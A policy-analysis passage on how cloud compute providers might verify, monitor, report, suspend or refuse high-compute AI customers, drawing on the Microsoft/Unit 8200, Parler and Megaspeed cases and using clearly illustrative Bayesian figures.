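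Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes how the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft cut off specified subscriptions but continued other services. Critics thought this was too little. One told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the "vast majority" of the contract with the Israeli military remained intact.

Microsoft also responded too late to stop the data from being moved. Within days of the Guardian's first article, Unit 8200 appears to have moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli officials who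 told local media that they had backed up the data and that the military's capabilities were unharmed. The officials had an interest in saying so, but the early transfer fits their account.

A compute provider could similarly combine an outside tip with its own usage records, without reading a customer's files. But if the investigation is public and takes seven weeks, the customer can prepare for the result. The provider could block large outgoing transfers during the investigation, but this would disrupt an honest customer almost as much as a suspension and should require similar evidence.

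Amazon acted much faster against Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the network's account at the end of the next day because Parler was not controlling posts that encouraged violence. Parler acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might encourage violence, but sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach.

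In its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected that argument because the next clause let Amazon suspend or terminate the service "immediately upon notice" if Parler was in breach, and Parler had not denied that it was. The judge therefore refused to make Amazon restore the service while the case continued, but did not make a final ruling on Parler's claims.

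Under Parler's contract, suspension and termination needed the same evidence. A customer about to spend $420 million on chips would probably negotiate for more protection. The ruling is good evidence that a US court will enforce a clause allowing an immediate cut-off, but a provider that has signed a different clause can't rely on the ruling.

### Interrupting a training run and returning the model

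Suspending a training run need not destroy it, and most of the damage comes from the delay. Developers regularly save the model's state in a checkpoint because large clusters often fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If the developer in the earlier example saves its work every 30 minutes, a sudden stop would lose at most half an hour of computing on 3,500 chips, worth $7,000. With an hour's warning, the developer would lose almost nothing.

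Interrupting a model already in use is worse, because the customer's own users lose the service immediately. If the provider is concerned about undeclared training, it could stop those 3,500 chips and leave the 500 that serve the existing model running.

Returning the model is technically easy. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, and a full checkpoint for resuming training takes up about 1 terabyte. The customer could copy the checkpoint in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Unit 8200 reportedly moved about 8,000 terabytes of data.

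Warning a customer before suspending service is a problem when the model itself is dangerous. A customer that seems to be training a model for cyberattacks can move it elsewhere before the suspension begins, so the provider would have to block outgoing copies before giving the warning. In an ordinary dispute about ownership or missing documents, the provider should return the model promptly.

Under the January 2026 licence conditions, a cloud provider may need BIS's agreement before it passes model weights to a user the licence does not name. The provider could keep an encrypted copy while it asks, but it should have no right to open or use the model, especially if it develops AI models of its own.

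### Contracts that are expensive to leave

A 30-day suspension of 4,000 chips would leave about $11.5 million of computing power unused. Under an ordinary take-or-pay contract, the two sides could argue for months about who should pay for it. The provider has little reason to investigate quickly if the customer always pays, and a strong reason to ignore the problem if it always has to pay itself. The contract could make the customer pay if the investigation confirms a breach, and the provider pay if it does not.

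Providers have less freedom to refuse customers they already have contracts with. If a provider already serves a company from China above the export limit and fails to get a licence by the February 2027 deadline, it may have to choose between breaking a five-year contract and losing access to new chips. Many contracts excuse a party from obligations that would be illegal to perform. But the rule threatens the provider's future chip supply and may not directly forbid the existing service, so the customer could argue that the excuse does not apply.

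Termination is hardest for a specialist cloud provider that depends on one customer and has borrowed against that customer's contract, because ending the contract could cause the provider to default on its loans. Its managers would have a strong incentive to accept a weak explanation from the customer.

A separate compliance team could help, but it would still work for a company that might not survive losing the customer. For customers this large, a regulator should be able to order a suspension after seeing the evidence. A binding order would take the decision away from a provider that depends on the customer, and could give the provider a better defence if the customer sued. The provider would still lose the revenue, so the regulator would also have to watch for providers hiding evidence to avoid an order.

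### Reasons, appeals and competing providers

The provider should normally tell the customer which rule or contract term it thinks the customer broke, and which facts it relied on. If the notice says "The register shows a parent company in Shenzhen that you did not disclose", a customer whose parent sold its shares last year can produce a record of the sale, but it would have nothing to correct if the notice said only "Your organisation presents an unacceptable risk". The provider may have to withhold some facts during a criminal investigation, but it can usually still name the missing document or the unexplained activity.

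British banks must generally give 90 days' notice before closing a payment account opened since 28 April 2026, and must explain why, with exceptions such as suspected serious crime. Ninety days would be a reasonable minimum when a cloud provider no longer wants a lawful customer. It would be too long for a compute customer that was breaking the law, because the customer could finish a large training run in that time.

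Courts can hear disputes, but they may be too slow or may decide a different question. The Parler ruling came ten days after Parler sued, which is fast for a court but almost half the length of a 23-day training run. The ruling also depended on the contract and on Parler not denying the breach. A customer wrongly matched to an entry on a government list needs someone to compare the records, which an independent reviewer could do within a few days. Official entries also contain mistakes, as the Megaspeed listing did.

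An independent reviewer matters most when the provider competes with the customer. Parler claimed that Amazon was trying to help Twitter, but the judge called its evidence "dwindlingly slight", partly because Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service. A cloud company that builds AI models has a much clearer interest in delaying a rival lab. AI companies already openly limit service for competitive reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

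A company is usually free to choose its customers, so Anthropic's decision was not necessarily unfair. Compute checks, however, could let a provider present a commercial decision as a security measure. When a customer competes with the provider, an outside reviewer should approve any suspension longer than a few days, and the provider's AI division should have no part in the decision.

Berger asks whether private companies should make such decisions at all. He worries that they may cut off lawful programs as well as abusive ones, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say. Published standards would help in both kinds of case but wouldn't settle political disputes about what counts as abuse, so a compute rule should rely mainly on facts a reviewer can check.

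### When banks close accounts to avoid risk

Banks often respond to money-laundering rules by avoiding whole groups of customers, a practice regulators call de-risking. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the US-Mexico border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high risk, because those customers attracted more attention from regulators. A 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profits, found that two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with banks. Only about 6% had lost an account, but many more had faced delayed payments or unusual requests for documents.

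Mild responses can still do harm. A delayed payment can hold up food or medicine, and a provider could damage a start-up by asking for new documents every week while its chip order waits. Even requests for documents, the mildest response, therefore need limits.

The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking identified profit as the main reason for the practice. A small account may not earn enough to pay for the extra checks. This suggests that compute providers would refuse small customers more readily than famous ones. A start-up with a Chinese investor that rents 300 chips may require hours of legal work and bring in little money, so a provider could decide to reject every company with a Chinese shareholder. That rule would be simple to administer but would exclude many customers the provider could legally serve.

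US policy has since turned against broad refusals by banks. In August 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to stop encouraging banks to drop customers because of "reputation risk", and said banks should base decisions on individual, objective assessments. That December, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, criticised nine large banks for past policies towards lawful industries such as oil, firearms and cryptocurrency. Some of the policies had required extra reviews before the bank would serve these customers, rather than banning them.

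The order does not cover compute providers, and it would be a poor reason to stop asking who owns a high-compute customer, since ownership can decide whether the service needs a licence. But it shows that enhanced checks can become a form of discrimination if the provider selects customers for them by industry or politics. A trigger such as 100 million TPP is easier to defend because it applies equally to every customer of that size.

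### Where refused customers go

Refusals by a few providers may do little more than redirect a customer. Parler came back online, without its older posts, just over a month after Amazon suspended it (SiliconANGLE, *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host*, 2021). Many large hosting companies had rejected it before a small provider, SkySilk, agreed to host it (The New York Times, 2021). Megaspeed also continued to import Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

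A customer that needs thousands of connected AI chips has fewer choices than a social network. Suppose 20 providers could supply them, each has an 80% chance of refusing a particular dishonest customer, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all 20 refuse is:

0.80²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

If each of 20 providers independently had a 95% chance of refusing a customer, the customer would still find a seller about 64% of the time. Real decisions are not independent, because a convincing false identity may fool every provider and a notorious customer may be refused by all of them. The 64% figure also applies only if the customer has time to try all 20. If each application takes three weeks, ten refusals would delay the customer by about seven months, which could matter a great deal in AI.

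Some refused customers will look for a provider abroad. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. A Chinese company can also rent domestic chips, although China has far less computing power than the United States. Refusal is therefore more likely to slow a determined, well-funded customer than to stop it. It works best when the customer needs a scarce chip that only a few careful companies supply.

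### Should providers share refusals?

Sharing refusals would make it harder for a rejected customer to get service by trying one provider after another. If one provider found a forged certificate of incorporation, other providers would not have to detect the forgery themselves. Small providers would gain the most, because they have fewer investigators and may attract customers whom larger companies have rejected.

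If providers shared a list of suspicions, one provider's mistake could follow a customer to every other provider. In the reporting example, the list would contain 11 honest customers for every dishonest one. Providers might also treat a listing as proof without checking the reason. Parler complained of something similar even without a formal list. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* describes court papers in which Parler claimed that Amazon's decision had made it "toxic" to other hosts.

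Competition law is another obstacle. If several cloud companies agree to refuse a customer that competes with some of them, the agreement could look like an illegal boycott. Telling each other that a document is forged is safer than agreeing on how to respond, though providers would still want clear legal permission to share this information.

US banks already share some information about closed accounts through ChexSystems, a private reporting agency. Consumers can see their records and dispute errors, and a bank that refuses someone because of a record must tell them where the record came from. Information generally stays in the system for five years. These protections apply to individuals, so a rule for cloud compute would have to give companies similar ones.

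A limited shared list of customers could work through the regulator. A provider would submit only confirmed facts, such as a forged document or a false statement about an owner, and the customer would have a chance to reply. The regulator would then tell other large providers what it had established, and each would make its own decision. Entries could expire after two years. Unproven suspicions would stay in confidential reports to the government, and customers would not be listed merely for declining to answer a question.

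### How the prospect of refusal affects the answers

Customers have little reason to answer difficult questions if refusing has no consequences. As with an expansion, the provider has the most leverage before it grants access to the chips. A developer that needs 4,000 chips to start training in March will usually produce its ownership records quickly if access depends on them.

After the provider has delivered computing capacity, suspending service would cost both sides money, and the customer may doubt that the provider would do it. A threat to withhold new capacity is more credible because carrying it out would not interrupt running work and would cost the provider only future sales. Withholding capacity can seriously delay a fast-growing developer, but it would have little effect on a customer that already has all the chips it wants.

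If a customer withdraws its order when the provider asks who is paying, the question may have been the reason, or another seller may just have been quicker. The provider should keep a record of the withdrawal in case the same people return under another company's name.

Automatic refusal can make customers' answers less honest, however. If a provider rejects every company with a Chinese parent, a company that has one gains nothing by admitting it. A company that might get a licence has good reason to tell the truth if honesty leads to a licence application or a smaller allocation and lying leads to termination. A company certain of rejection still has reason to lie, so the provider has to rely on evidence about it from someone else.

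## The duties combined: three customers compared

A provider would apply all seven duties to the same customer, and what one check finds affects how much the next is worth. The combined effect also varies a great deal between customers. Consider three invented ones, all of which rent B200 chips from the same specialist AI cloud at $4 per chip hour:

- **The developer** is a famous American AI laboratory. It has used the provider for two years and has a five-year take-or-pay contract for 40,000 chips, worth about $7 billion.
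- **The intermediary** is a Singapore company that its owners formed six weeks ago. It orders 4,000 chips for three years, offers a $63 million deposit and says it will rent the chips to small businesses in Southeast Asia.
- **The start-up** is a two-year-old Canadian company that makes video software and pays by the hour. Its use rises from 300 chips to 3,000 in a month.

A duty can help by giving the provider a new fact, making a known fact more reliable, or passing a known fact to someone who can act on it.

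### The developer

The provider already knows who the developer is, who runs it and who its main investors are. Identity checks would help only with the administrators, who will change many times in five years. The provider would learn nothing new from an ownership check unless control of the company changed. It would also learn nothing new from "AI training" as a declared purpose, although a dated schedule of large training runs would be more useful.

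Monitoring would add a little, mainly by showing how many of the 40,000 chips are training a model and how many are serving one.

Reporting would change the most. If the developer also rents 60,000 chips from two other providers, only an official who receives all three providers' reports can add up the total. The reports would have to be triggered by size, because a provider would rarely have suspicions to report about this customer. The power to refuse service adds almost nothing, since the provider would be very reluctant to use it.

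### The intermediary

Here nearly every duty adds something:

| Duty | What the provider knew already | What the duty changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | The company's name, its signatory and the bank that sent the deposit | More reliable: the register entry and the signatory's authority. New: the administrators' names |
| Beneficial ownership and end users | The direct shareholder, and perhaps a guarantor | New: the rest of the ownership chain, the source of the deposit and the large end users |
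| Declared purpose | "Resale" | New, but only if each large end user describes its own work |
| Ongoing monitoring | 4,000 chips on the bill | New: whether the chips run many small jobs or one large one |
| Periodic re-verification | Little until the contract ends in three years | More reliable: a list of large end users that stays up to date |
| Reporting | Its own doubts | Passed on: an official can compare the names with other providers' reports |
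| Refusal | Its right to decline the order | No new fact, but a strong reason for the intermediary to answer |

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends that chip sellers check whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the United States first restricted these chips. It also lists as a warning sign a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. A compute provider could ask the intermediary the same questions.

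The incorporation date can mislead, though. Megaspeed's business filings date the legal entity to 2015, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), although news reports often say it was founded in 2023. It was called 7Road International until March 2023. A check of the incorporation date alone would have cleared Megaspeed, so a provider would also have needed to check the name change and the sole shareholder, Swiftdata, which dates only from October 2023.

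### The start-up

The provider knows about the start-up's growth because it supplied the chips, but it may not know why the start-up is growing. The start-up's product may have become popular, or the start-up may have begun training a large model. It may also be renting chips to someone else, or a thief may have its access keys.

Re-verification is the most urgent duty here, and the expansion has to trigger it because the next yearly review could be eleven months away. Growing from 300 chips to 3,000 took the start-up from 10.8 million TPP, just under the limit in the 2026 remote access rule, to 108 million. Last month, its ownership may not have affected whether anyone needed an export licence, but it could now determine whether the provider's chip supplier needs one. An old ownership record is therefore worth checking again, and if the provider never made one, it will be learning the whole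 ownership chain for the first time.

The identity check should begin with a phone call to a known director to confirm that the company ordered the extra chips. The original declared purpose, "video software", may still be true without explaining why the company needs more chips. Monitoring could show within days whether the chips are being used to train models or serve them, and the company could then explain the increase in a new declaration. The regulator would learn from a routine report about a customer it had probably never heard of.

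The provider could refuse further expansion until the start-up answers. Suspending access to all 3,000 chips would be excessive without signs of theft or another serious breach, and could ruin an honest company.

### How much one warning should count

Suppose the provider asks the intermediary for its ownership records and finds a gap. The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to judge how worried it should be:

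odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 50 is odds of 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the suspicion is true, divided by how often it appears when the suspicion is false.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose 1 in 50 intermediaries hides an end user that the law forbids the provider to serve. The ownership check flags 80% of these intermediaries and 10% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8:

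1/49 × 0.80/0.10 = 8/49

Odds of 8 to 49 are a probability of 8 ÷ 57, or about 14%. Of 1,000 intermediaries, 20 hide a forbidden end user. The check flags 16 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980, so only 16 of the 114 flagged intermediaries hide one.

The check catches 80% of intermediaries that hide a forbidden user, but an intermediary it flags has only a 14% chance of hiding one, so about six flags in seven are wrong. That chance is still seven times the starting figure of 2%, which is a good reason to hold the order and ask more questions, but a poor reason to refuse the customer permanently. An intermediary that passes the check has about a 0.5% chance of hiding a forbidden user.

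Suppose the provider only asks the intermediary to tick a box saying that it has no forbidden end users. Perhaps 99% of honest intermediaries tick it, and so do 97% of dishonest ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or 0.98, so the provider learns almost nothing, and the probability that the intermediary is dishonest falls only from 2% to 1.96%.

A refusal to tick the box is more informative. On the same figures, 3% of dishonest intermediaries and 1% of honest ones refuse, so a refusal raises the probability that an intermediary is dishonest to about 6%. BIS likewise treats unwillingness to attest as a possible red flag.

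The ticked box is also weak legal protection. Morgan Lewis' *Global data center projects face expanding US national security scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's advice to the industry, warns that enforcement officials are unlikely to accept a customer's certification as sufficient if the circumstances suggest a high probability of diversion.

### Checks that repeat each other

The provider could multiply the odds again for each new piece of evidence, but only if the pieces are independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls independence a "strong assumption" for medical tests done one after another, and it is at least as strong an assumption for a company's paperwork.

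Suppose the intermediary's director supplies both the ownership chart and a list of clients. If a check of the client list had the same 80% and 10% rates and was independent of the first check, a second flag would raise the probability that the intermediary is dishonest from 14% to 57%. But an honest new company with disorganised records will often fail both checks. Among intermediaries that have already failed the first, the second might flag 90% of the dishonest ones and 60% of the honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises only to about 20%.

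Passing both checks can be just as misleading. If the checks were independent, together they would miss 4% of the 20 dishonest intermediaries, or fewer than one. If anyone who can forge a convincing ownership chart can also forge a client list, the checks would miss four. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where a second test is less likely to catch a case that the first missed when the two tests tend to agree.

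Asking Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata, to confirm the answers may not help either. According to AsiaOne, the same two people are the only listed officers of both companies. That is legal and not unusual, but a letter from Swiftdata confirming Megaspeed's statements could have been written by the same people who made those statements. An audit commissioned by the customer, like the chip count Megaspeed has ordered from a law firm, is better evidence if the auditors count the chips themselves. The provider should still ask who chose the auditors and what they were allowed to see.

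Warning signs can overlap too. BIS's guidance lists having received no advanced chips before October 2022 and having little or no online presence. The six-week-old intermediary would match both, and would also fail the incorporation test. All three signs mostly reflect the fact that the company is new, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence. If each ratio were 5, multiplying them would give 125 and a 72% probability that the intermediary was hiding someone, while counting the company's newness once would give about 9%.

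*Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report tests for suspect honey, suggests including only one of two results if they are strongly correlated. That cautious rule would work here.

### Checks that need each other

Some duties are of little use until the provider has carried out others. For example, an ownership check depends on a verified identity, because an impostor can give a respectable company's registration number. The provider might then trace that company's owners correctly and learn nothing about the actual customer.

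Monitoring also depends on knowing who each user is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that providers link their usage logs to unique user identities and that regulators inspect both. Without that link, the logs would not show when several accounts belong to one organisation.

The most useful pair is a declaration and the machine records that could contradict it. Suppose the provider gives the flagged intermediary 300 chips while it investigates, and the intermediary declares that it will divide them among 40 small clients. Three weeks later, the records show that all 300 chips have been working on one job. Perhaps this happens with 60% of intermediaries that hide a forbidden user and 5% of the others, some of which have simply found one large, lawful client. The likelihood ratio is 12:

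8/49 × 12 = 96/49, or about 66%

Multiplying is more reasonable here because the provider produced the machine records itself, and messy ownership papers do not make chips run a single job. The provider needs to compare the records with the declaration, because many customers rent 300 chips to run one job, so the records mean little on their own, and a declaration that nothing checks is only a formality.

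Independent evidence also has to address the right question. The January 2026 licence conditions in the Federal Register require an outside laboratory to review every shipment and confirm what the chips can do. The exporter's word is therefore no longer the only evidence of the chips' capabilities, but the laboratory cannot determine who will use them over a network.

### How the order changes with the aim

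The most valuable duty for one customer can be nearly useless for another, or for the same customer if the government's aim is different. One reasonable ranking, with the most useful duty first, is:

| Customer | Export control | Safety oversight | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Re-verification if control changes; little else | Reporting; dated declarations; monitoring | Administrators' identities; monitoring for stolen access |
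| **Intermediary** | End users and ownership; monitoring; reporting | Monitoring; end users; reporting | End users' identities; access records; quick suspension |
| **Start-up** | Re-verification of ownership at the expansion; reporting | Monitoring; a new declaration; reporting | Administrators' identities; monitoring; quick suspension |

The developer's ownership is clear, so a provider that wants only to comply with export rules should spend most of its time on the intermediary.

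For safety oversight, the developer is the most important of the three customers because it is the most likely to train a model with dangerous new abilities. It is also the customer the provider has the least reason to distrust. The government may not know what the developer is about to do, and another identity check would not reveal it.

Misuse may take only a few chips for a few hours, so identity checks and access records matter more than the size of the contract, and a monthly report would usually arrive too late.

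### The assumptions that matter most

Nobody appears to have published the share of intermediaries that hide a forbidden end user, or the error rates of the checks. Small changes to the illustrative figures make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Probability after one flag |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| 1 in 500 intermediaries hides a forbidden user | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 does | 47% |
| The check catches every hidden user | 17% |
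| The check wrongly flags 5% of the others, not 10% | 25% |

Halving false alarms improves a flag's reliability far more than catching every offender would. A provider could therefore gain more by letting honest customers explain gaps in their records than by adding another form that dishonest customers can fill in. But catching more offenders matters more if the provider is mainly worried about intermediaries that pass every check.

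The ranking of duties also assumes that the provider starts with detailed commercial records on the developer and few on the intermediary. If the developer bought the same chips through a reseller, the end-user check on the developer would move from the bottom of the list to near the top.

The sums are also right only if customers don't change their behaviour in response to the checks. An intermediary that knew the provider was looking for single large jobs could run some small ones as cover, which would make the likelihood ratio of 12 too high. The provider would have to get people to try to defeat its checks, and revise the figures when they succeeded.
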